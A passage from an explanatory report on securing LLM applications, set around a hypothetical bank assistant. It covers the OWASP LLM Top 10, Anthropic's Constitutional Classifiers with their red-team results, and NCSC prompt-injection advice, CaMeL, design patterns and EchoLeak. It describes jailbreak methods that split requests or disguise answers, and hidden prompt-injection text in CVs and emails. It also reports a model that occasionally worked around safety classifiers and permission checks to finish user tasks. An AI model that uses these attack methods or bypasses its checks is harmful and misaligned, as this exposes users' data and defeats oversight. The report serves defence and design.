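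Excessive agency, the third entry, concerns the damage a system can do when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists OWASP's three main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The bank would have all three if its lookup tool could also change a customer's address, its database account could delete records, and refunds went out without anyone's approval.

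The entry overlaps with output handling. In one scenario from the 2025 text, a chatbot passes its response unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. Validation could have stopped that response. If the developers had left the administrative functions out of the extension, the response could not have shut it down.

OWASP recommends a deterministic policy engine for requests that need special privileges. This is a program that applies fixed rules at the moment of action. After a schema establishes that a refund request has the right format, the policy engine can check that the customer made the payment, that the bank has not already refunded it and that the amount is within a limit. Respan adds that the engine should check the intent behind a request, which is difficult with fixed rules. The bank could approximate this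 check by asking the customer to press a confirmation button outside the chat.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-led the 2026 edition, makes similar recommendations in a column that Constantin (2026) summarises in *The hardest AI security problems*. Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's restricted identity, policy checks between the model and other software, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. He is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin tells readers to keep both roles in mind.

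Eric reviewed the remedies OWASP recommends and found that those for six of the ten entries rely on least privilege, authorisation outside the model or checks by the receiving software. The other four entries, which are supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation, need other measures, such as verifying where a model came from or capping what the bank spends on it. OWASP also has a separate list for AI agents, which it first published in December 2025.

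### The evidence behind the list

Expert judgment still largely determines the ranking, and it conflicts with the incident data on the most prominent entry, prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP explains that developers work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if companies failed to notice injections or recorded the resulting data leak without its cause. The data therefore cannot establish Invicti's claim that the low count means the defences are working.

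The opposite happened with misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest disagreement on the list, and the incident data was weighted only enough to raise misinformation from ninth to seventh. Votes and incidents agreed much more closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, so the evidence for second and third place is stronger than the evidence for first.

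Some of the experts also have a commercial interest in the subject. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) named four new sponsors from the security industry. It also quoted a Palo Alto Networks executive, who said that the company was proud to contribute to the list and that it sells products for the same risks. Such companies see many attacks that outsiders do not, but they benefit when customers worry about those attacks.

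Improper output handling fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026. Invicti attributes the latest fall to the growing urgency of other risks and notes that the entry's scope has widened. Eric describes an OWASP diagram that places it among the weaknesses that amplify an attack, which seldom start one but can make a successful prompt injection much more damaging. The low rank is therefore a poor reason for the bank to delay encoding its web page. The case for encoding and parameterised queries rests on how browsers and databases process text, and the bank can test both on its own system.

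The incident data cannot show what share of LLM applications mishandle output. OWASP's list for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, so analysts can measure how common a flaw is among them. The LLM list's 7,714 incidents are all problems that someone found and reported, and there is no matching count of applications that had none. Public vulnerability databases also mainly cover software that many organisations use, so a flaw in an assistant one bank built for itself would rarely appear in them.

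## Anthropic's output classifiers and what their tests show

Developers use an output guardrail to check whether a customer should read the assistant's output, because encoding and schemas can't do this. The AI company Anthropic has published the design and test results of one such guardrail, called Constitutional Classifiers.

The classifiers protect Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The main tests cover detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a bank's filter for account numbers, for example, would need its own tests.

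### Training classifiers from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that set out permitted and forbidden categories of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but forbidding recipes for mustard gas. The permitted categories help keep the classifiers from blocking harmless content, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

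In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how the method turns these rules into training examples. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category and then answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can add a rule, generate more examples and retrain the classifiers.

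The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, including for attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Chat products usually show text as the model produces it, and checking only the full answer would delay this, so the output classifier has to judge unfinished text. Each training example has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier produces an estimate *p*ₜ after *t* tokens, and training penalises the gap between *p*ₜ and *y* at every position. During training, the researchers gradually replace *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system is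 used, where a single high estimate ends the answer permanently.

If the bank's page displays replies word by word, a customer may read half of a bad reply before the guardrail stops it. The bank can avoid this by holding back the whole draft until the guardrail has checked it, though this delays the reply. It should certainly do so for refund requests, because the refund program can't use a partial request.

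### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 people actively took part. They knew how the system was built, tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate the testers spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

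The main target was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a domain. The researchers reason that someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to carry out a complicated process. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six.

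The prototype that achieved this strong result could not have been sold as a product, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers then built a more practical version of the classifiers by training from a smaller model, expanding the list of harmless categories and adjusting the thresholds. Its rules covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training examples, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5 per cent with them. In its summary, Anthropic describes 10,000 generated prompts and gives a success rate of 4.4 per cent with the classifiers.

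The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would probably have met more refusals than the average user.

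In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of this system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

Two features of the demonstration made the attackers' work easier. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could update them in normal operation.

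The system looked very strong in the automated test, which used a fixed collection of attacks, but people who could adjust their attacks broke it within a week. Such adaptive testing has defeated many published defences. Researchers at Anthropic gave a similar warning about their own classifiers that use less compute, writing that best practice called for adaptive red teaming before anyone relied on the performance figures.

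### The output classifier's share of the protection

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the HackerOne programme. The prompts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14 per cent against the normal model. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The baseline is low, probably because testers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, which often made the questions less harmful.

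The input classifier therefore accounted for most of the improvement on these prompts. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks. A developer who checked only inputs or only outputs could not expect the combined result.

One report from the programme looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to involve an ordinary software bug. The output classifier correctly flagged answers, but the server then sent users up to 128 more tokens. A bank that tests its guardrail separately from its web page could miss the same kind of bug.

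The focus on universal jailbreaks also limits what the bank can learn from these results. Testers extracted some forbidden information, and more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions. One answer out of ten may not help someone much in making a weapon that takes many steps, but a single reply containing another customer's balance is a breach for the bank.

### The 2026 redesign

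*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the 2025 design found two kinds of attack that got past it. In one, the attacker split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which did not have the question, did not flag it. Both attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers.

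The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with its prompt. A coded answer is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the request for a code. But the new classifier used a larger model to check outputs, so the safeguards needed 50 per cent more computing power.

Anthropic offset the added computation by first screening every exchange with a small classifier, which passes only the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange gets a closer check instead of a refusal.

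The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations for each token. A probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. The formula is *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is the activations, *w* is the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations to process the text, so the probe adds almost no computation.

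A single odd token could give a harmless answer a high score, so the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions on eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

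| Version | High-risk attacks found | Cost of safeguards (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

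The clearest improvement is in computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1 per cent for the final version, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original.

The 87 per cent fall in refusals reported in the same article is less straightforward. It compares the 0.05 per cent in the table with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the 2025 design themselves, it refused only 0.073 per cent of ordinary traffic. The final version's refusal rate was about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the rates of the two intermediate versions.

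The evidence for greater resistance to attack rests on very few events. By a rough calculation, if the final version were no better than the 2025 design and testers found high-risk attacks at random, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The numbers alone therefore do not rule out luck, though the result is encouraging and there is a good reason to judge both sides of a conversation together.

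The outcome also depends on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### False positives when attacks are rare

A guardrail that refuses only a fraction of 1 per cent of harmless requests can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because attacks can be even rarer. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guardrail catches 95 per cent of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The guardrail stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

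Only about one blocked request in 54 is therefore an attack. If employees review every block, they will spend nearly all their time on innocent customers' requests and may start dismissing the alerts. With a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the guardrail would wrongly block about 500 requests, and roughly one blocked request in six would be an attack.

These proportions depend on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, the first guardrail would still block about 5,000 innocent ones to stop nine or ten attacks. A developer can therefore learn little from a catch rate without a false positive rate and some idea of how common attacks are. The bank can measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before it lets the guardrail block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this in a month-long trial of their final version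 on real traffic.

Some groups of users may also be blocked far more often than the average. A guardrail against help with computer intrusion will mostly inconvenience security professionals, because their legitimate work resembles an attacker's. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 42 per cent of one benchmark before the release of Opus 5 and on 5 per cent with that model. Both figures are far higher than the 0.05 per cent for general traffic, because a benchmark of difficult technical tasks contains very different requests.

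### Two checks that fail together

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10 per cent of harmful outputs, and the system blocks anything either of them flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if the second misses 80 per cent of the outputs the first missed, together they miss 8 per cent. The bank would then have paid for a second guardrail that stops only two more of every hundred harmful outputs, and it would also have to accept both guardrails' false positives.

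Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to make overlapping errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different checks ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another of the same kind.

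If the checks instead work in sequence, with the second examining only what the first has flagged, an attack gets through when either one misses it. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 19 per cent. This arrangement saves money and reduces false positives, but it is safe only if the first check is very sensitive. The researchers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests.

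A model's training and its system prompt are further layers of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes tests of harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. With the production classifiers switched off and no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67 per cent of the time. With the Claude.ai system prompt, this rose to 99.53 per cent, while refusals of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34 per cent.

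A system prompt can be very effective against ordinary harmful requests, but these percentages do not measure how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

### The classifiers in use

The system card describes a similar two-stage guardrail against harmful cyber activity in Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cyber security to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic says it modelled the design on Constitutional Classifiers. It trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and attacks from automated testers, and gave more weight to long tasks carried out by agents.

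Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is only for vetted people and organisations. This gives Anthropic another way to deal with false positives, because it can verify security professionals and let them use Mythos.

When the guardrail flags a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user with an innocent request gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. The bank could similarly send doubtful cases to an employee. Anthropic acknowledges that the guardrail still blocks some harmless work. The company chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable than its predecessors. It expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has.

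Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, also attacked this guardrail, spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers produced a working program by combining material that Fable 5.1 was allowed to provide with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Still, better training would not prevent such combinations, because a guardrail can check only the text that passes through it, not what someone later builds from acceptable pieces.

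Gray Swan, another security company, used an automated attacker and got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

Models, as well as users, can get around guardrails. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to complete a user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. They are a reason to run guardrails where the model cannot alter them and to limit the actions it can take.

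Anthropic has continued to use automated filters in its later models. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) lists filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and broader safeguards for the more capable Opus 5.5. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), the company still offers a public model with strong cyber and biology safeguards and a less restricted one for approved organisations.

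### Raising the cost of an attack

Anthropic does not claim that its classifiers will stop every jailbreak, but in 2025 it argued that the few that get through take far more effort to find. That delay would give it time to watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and retrain the classifiers against any new technique.

The tests give this argument some support. Finding the one high-risk attack on the final version took 30 hours, and the tester had feedback that a real attacker would lack. A successful attack can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had defeated the 2025 design, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with the first and 32 per cent with the second. The difference between the two attacks worried them, because it suggests that attackers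 could find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

However, thirty hours is less than a working week, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak can share it. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and reacts. Anthropic had to react in 2026, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result against a known technique, but it does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

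Delay is most valuable when an attacker needs many successes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would not be true if the attacker had a universal jailbreak.

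An attacker who wants one customer's balance from the bank needs to succeed only once, and the bank cannot take the information back after sending the reply. Updating the guardrail later would not help that customer, though it would protect others. An action limit on the lookup service would have protected the customer from the start. A guardrail is more useful to the bank for replies that permissions cannot control, such as an explanation of its refund policy that sends the customer to a fraudulent website.

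## The UK cyber agency's advice on prompt injection

A classifier that looks for dangerous chemistry won't detect hidden text in a receipt that makes the bank's assistant recommend dropping a dispute. In December 2025 the NCSC published a blog post on this kind of attack, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post is for security professionals and is not formal guidance, but it goes further than the 2023 guidelines, which mentioned prompt injection once. It argues that developers may never be able to fix the weakness and should design their systems on that assumption.

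### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C had noticed that many people with experience in web security assume prompt injection is like SQL injection. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to databases. In SQL injection, a poorly written program inserts untrusted text into a command, and the database runs part of that text. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and one unprotected field on a web page can expose or alter a whole database.

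Parameterised queries keep commands and values separate, so one can't be mistaken for the other. Encoding does much the same to prevent cross-site scripting. Some ARM processors tag memory by its purpose and enforce the separation in hardware.

Prompt injection looks like another case of the same problem. In David C's example, a recruiter's system gives an LLM each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate's data has acted as an instruction, so an experienced web developer would naturally look for the equivalent of a parameterised query.

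A database handles commands and stored values differently, but an LLM has no such separation. It only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter gives it an instruction and a candidate's CV, both reach it as parts of one sequence. The developer can label the CV as data, but the label is more text, and how likely the model is to follow it depends on its training.

Researchers have tried to detect injection attempts, mark data more clearly, and train models to prioritize genuine instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. StruQ, a method described in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), comes closer to a real boundary. Ordinary software puts instructions and data into separate channels, and developers train the model to follow only the instruction channel. The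 software separates the channels reliably, but the model's adherence to the instruction channel is still a learned tendency.

The article concludes that prompt injection may well never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. This conclusion is based on how current LLMs work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with a proper boundary between instructions and data, though that possibility hardly matters to a bank choosing a model today.

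David C also fears a wave of prompt injection attacks like the earlier wave of SQL injection, because developers are now adding generative AI to most kinds of application. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

### The confusable deputy

The article suggests comparing prompt injection instead to an old class of flaw called the confused deputy, in which a program has more authority than the person using it, and that person can trick it into using that authority for them. Suppose the bank has a printing service that can write to every folder, and a junior employee asks it to save a report over the payroll file. The employee doesn't have permission to change that file, but the service does, so it overwrites the payroll data.

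Developers can fix the printing service by making it check the employee's permissions instead of its own. This works because the service can identify who made the request. An LLM that has read a customer's message and a shop's receipt has no reliable record of which one led it to call a tool. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable", and argues that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot remove the risk. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

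The bank can still apply the classical fix around the model, as it does by limiting the lookup service to the logged-in customer's records. But that fix would not stop the shop from using the assistant to withdraw the customer's own dispute. She is allowed to withdraw it, so a permission check would pass even though the instruction came from the shop.

### What the article tells developers to do

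The advice has four headings, which follow the European technical standard. The first is awareness. Many, but not all, courses on building AI systems now cover prompt injection, and even experienced web developers often don't understand it well. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk also need to know that no product will eliminate it.

David C puts most weight on secure design. When a system calls tools based on a model's output, its developers should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. They can answer this without predicting how an injection might be worded. For the bank's assistant, the answer would be very different for a tool that reads one customer's transactions and a tool that pays refunds to any account. Developers should then rely mainly on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious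 text away from the model.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022. When an LLM processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't give an outsider who emails it access to its internal tools, so a model reading that email shouldn't have access either.

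The rule is simple but quite restrictive in practice. A shop has no right to see the bank's records, so once the assistant had read the receipt, it could no longer look up the customer's transactions, which is what she asked it to do. Looking up the transactions first doesn't fully solve this, because they would still be in the model's context when the receipt arrives, even if the bank then removed the lookup tool. To keep the feature, the bank has to read the receipt in a system separate from the model that uses the tools.

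The third heading covers ways to make an attack harder. Microsoft researchers found that marking external content as data makes injection less likely to succeed, and even putting it inside XML tags can help. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including this kind of marking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several families of defence and concludes that they reduce the risk without solving the problem. It also notes that the studies behind them used different agents, attacks and measures of success.

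David C is even more wary of lists of known bad phrases. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" would catch the candidate's CV, but there are infinitely many other ways to phrase the same request. The article also advises being wary of commercial products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and preferring suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

The last heading is monitoring, which means logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so their failed attempts can reveal them. At the bank, a refused request for another customer's account would be a particularly good sign of an attack, because the assistant would rarely make one in normal use.

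Tool calls matter here because the conversation may look normal. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026), reporting on a public competition to attack AI agents, note that users tend to see only an agent's final response. An attack can therefore make the agent take a harmful action without leaving any trace in that response.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The first design David C cites is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It derives the control flow (which steps happen and in what order) from the user's request alone. Untrusted text can supply values for those steps but cannot add steps or change their order.

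Suppose the customer asks the bank's assistant to check the attached receipt against her account and open a dispute if the shop charged her twice. In such a system, a first model sees her request but not the receipt. It writes a short program that fetches her recent transactions, extracts the shop's name and the amount from the receipt, counts the matching payments, and opens a dispute if there are two. Ordinary software runs the program. For the extraction step, it calls a second model, which reads the receipt but has no tools. The software stores the second model's answer under a name such as "amount", which the first model can refer to without seeing its value.

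Hidden text in the receipt can still make the second model return the wrong amount. But the program contains no step for sending money or withdrawing a dispute, and the text cannot add one.

Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker can still change the values that pass through them. If the customer had asked for a payment to the shop, the program would include a payment step, and the receipt could supply a fraudster's account number. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool runs. A bank's policy might forbid payments to any account number that came from an attachment, or require the customer to confirm the number first.

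CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness in a test reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The paper compared CaMeL with its own design on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents do their work and how often injected text hijacks them. The paper's design, which kept its own enforcement on throughout, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison covers one part of one benchmark and comes from researchers with a competing system, but it suggests that much of the lost usefulness is due to CaMeL's particular way of enforcing policies.

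Someone also has to write the policies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* points out that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems hold only relative to a specification that exists in advance, and raises the question of where that specification should come from. If a bank forgot to restrict changes of address, the software would not protect them, however carefully it enforced everything else.

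The work that followed in 2026 has been largely academic. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* formally studies agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, with a trusted monitor that allows or denies each tool call. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), groups CaMeL with other defences that restrict tool calls and generally leave the model unchanged. These defences are therefore attractive to a bank that rents its model and cannot retrain it.

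### Six design patterns and their costs

The second work that David C cites, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is less ambitious and probably more useful to an ordinary developer. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask what narrower agents can safely do. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

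| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developers did not foresee, and any discussion of the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Changing course because of what the data contains | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
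| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which another step combines | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Distort the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | A planner that can react to what the text says | Distort the values that the second model returns |
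| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can write out as a program in advance | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Replies that take up the details of what the user wrote | Influence whatever the model passed on before the removal |

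Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the recruiter's system, one of their ten case studies, to show how a pattern works. An isolated model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the candidates from those fields. Hidden text in a CV can still exaggerate that candidate's experience, but the candidate could also do this by lying in the visible text. The hidden text can't lower a rival's score, because the model that reads it has no access to the rival's CV.

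The recruiter may want features that this design lacks. If the system also writes a free-form summary of the best candidates, a model has to read their CVs together, which makes the system vulnerable to prompt injection again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that one model use the recruiter's request and the job advertisement to write a summary template with gaps, and that isolated models read the CVs and fill in the gaps. The summaries would be safer but more formulaic.

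Planning first restricts some other systems very little. An email assistant asked to send a holiday notice, for example, rarely needs to change its plan because of what an incoming email contains. However, an attacker could still manipulate the contents of the messages it sends, which could leak private information outside the company.

Another case study is a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, which resembles the bank's assistant. The shop wrote the documents that the chatbot consults, so the main danger is the customer's prompt, including a malicious one that somebody else has tricked the customer into pasting. The paper suggests two designs, a list of approved requests and context minimisation. A bank that accepts receipts also needs protection from outside documents, so it would probably combine these designs with a separate model for reading attachments. Combining patterns is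 one of the paper's two main recommendations, because no single pattern is likely to be enough.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count user confirmation among the good practices that every agent should adopt where possible, but they consider it weak as the main defence because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. In their example of an assistant that manages files, users would have to confirm many commands that only a computer expert could understand.

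The case studies assess each design's usefulness and security by reasoning, without measuring attack rates or completed tasks. This matters less for security than it would with a classifier, because no benchmark is needed to show that a model without tools can't call one. The estimates of lost usefulness are less certain, and a bank would have to test a pattern on its own customers' requests to measure the loss.

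### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

These patterns fit broad assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot least well. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, documents and chats, so it reads messages from outsiders and internal company files as part of the same work. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls it the first real-world prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system that required no click from the victim. An outsider could make Copilot retrieve and leak a company's internal data just by having it process an email. The data at risk included chat histories, documents and content in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, according to *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) by the security company Field Effect. The flaw received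 a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done, but it is not evidence that any company was harmed.

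The incident supports David C's low opinion of filters. The attack succeeded even though Copilot already had a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter that removed some external links from its output, and browser rules that blocked content from unapproved domains. But the browser rules are a deterministic safeguard, and the attack got past them too. Fixed rules are predictable, but they block only the routes their developers anticipated.

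The privilege rule applies to the case more directly. An outsider who writes to an employee has no right to read the company's files, so under the rule a model processing the outsider's email would have no access to them either. Instead, an outsider's text reached data that only insiders should see, which the case study calls an "LLM scope violation".

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, sees the EchoLeak attack as an extended version of those already found in a dozen products. He attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, so developers have some choice about which to give up. But an assistant that drafts replies to outsiders from internal documents needs all three, so its developers would have to rely on a weaker protection, such as having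 an employee read each draft before it is sent.

EchoLeak also shows that a patch can close one route for prompt injection without removing the underlying weakness. Microsoft closed the reported route some months after learning of it, which was worth doing, but the model still reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

### Falling attack rates in 2026

Since David C's article appeared, AI companies have reported large improvements in their models' resistance to injected instructions. When the article appeared, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most resistant models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 4.7 per cent of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100.

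In February 2026, the prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

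Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July, has much lower figures. The company tested the model against attackers who had refined their methods on the same scenarios or on earlier models. The percentages below show how many of all attempts succeeded, and the numbers in brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
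|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also added a classifier that checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

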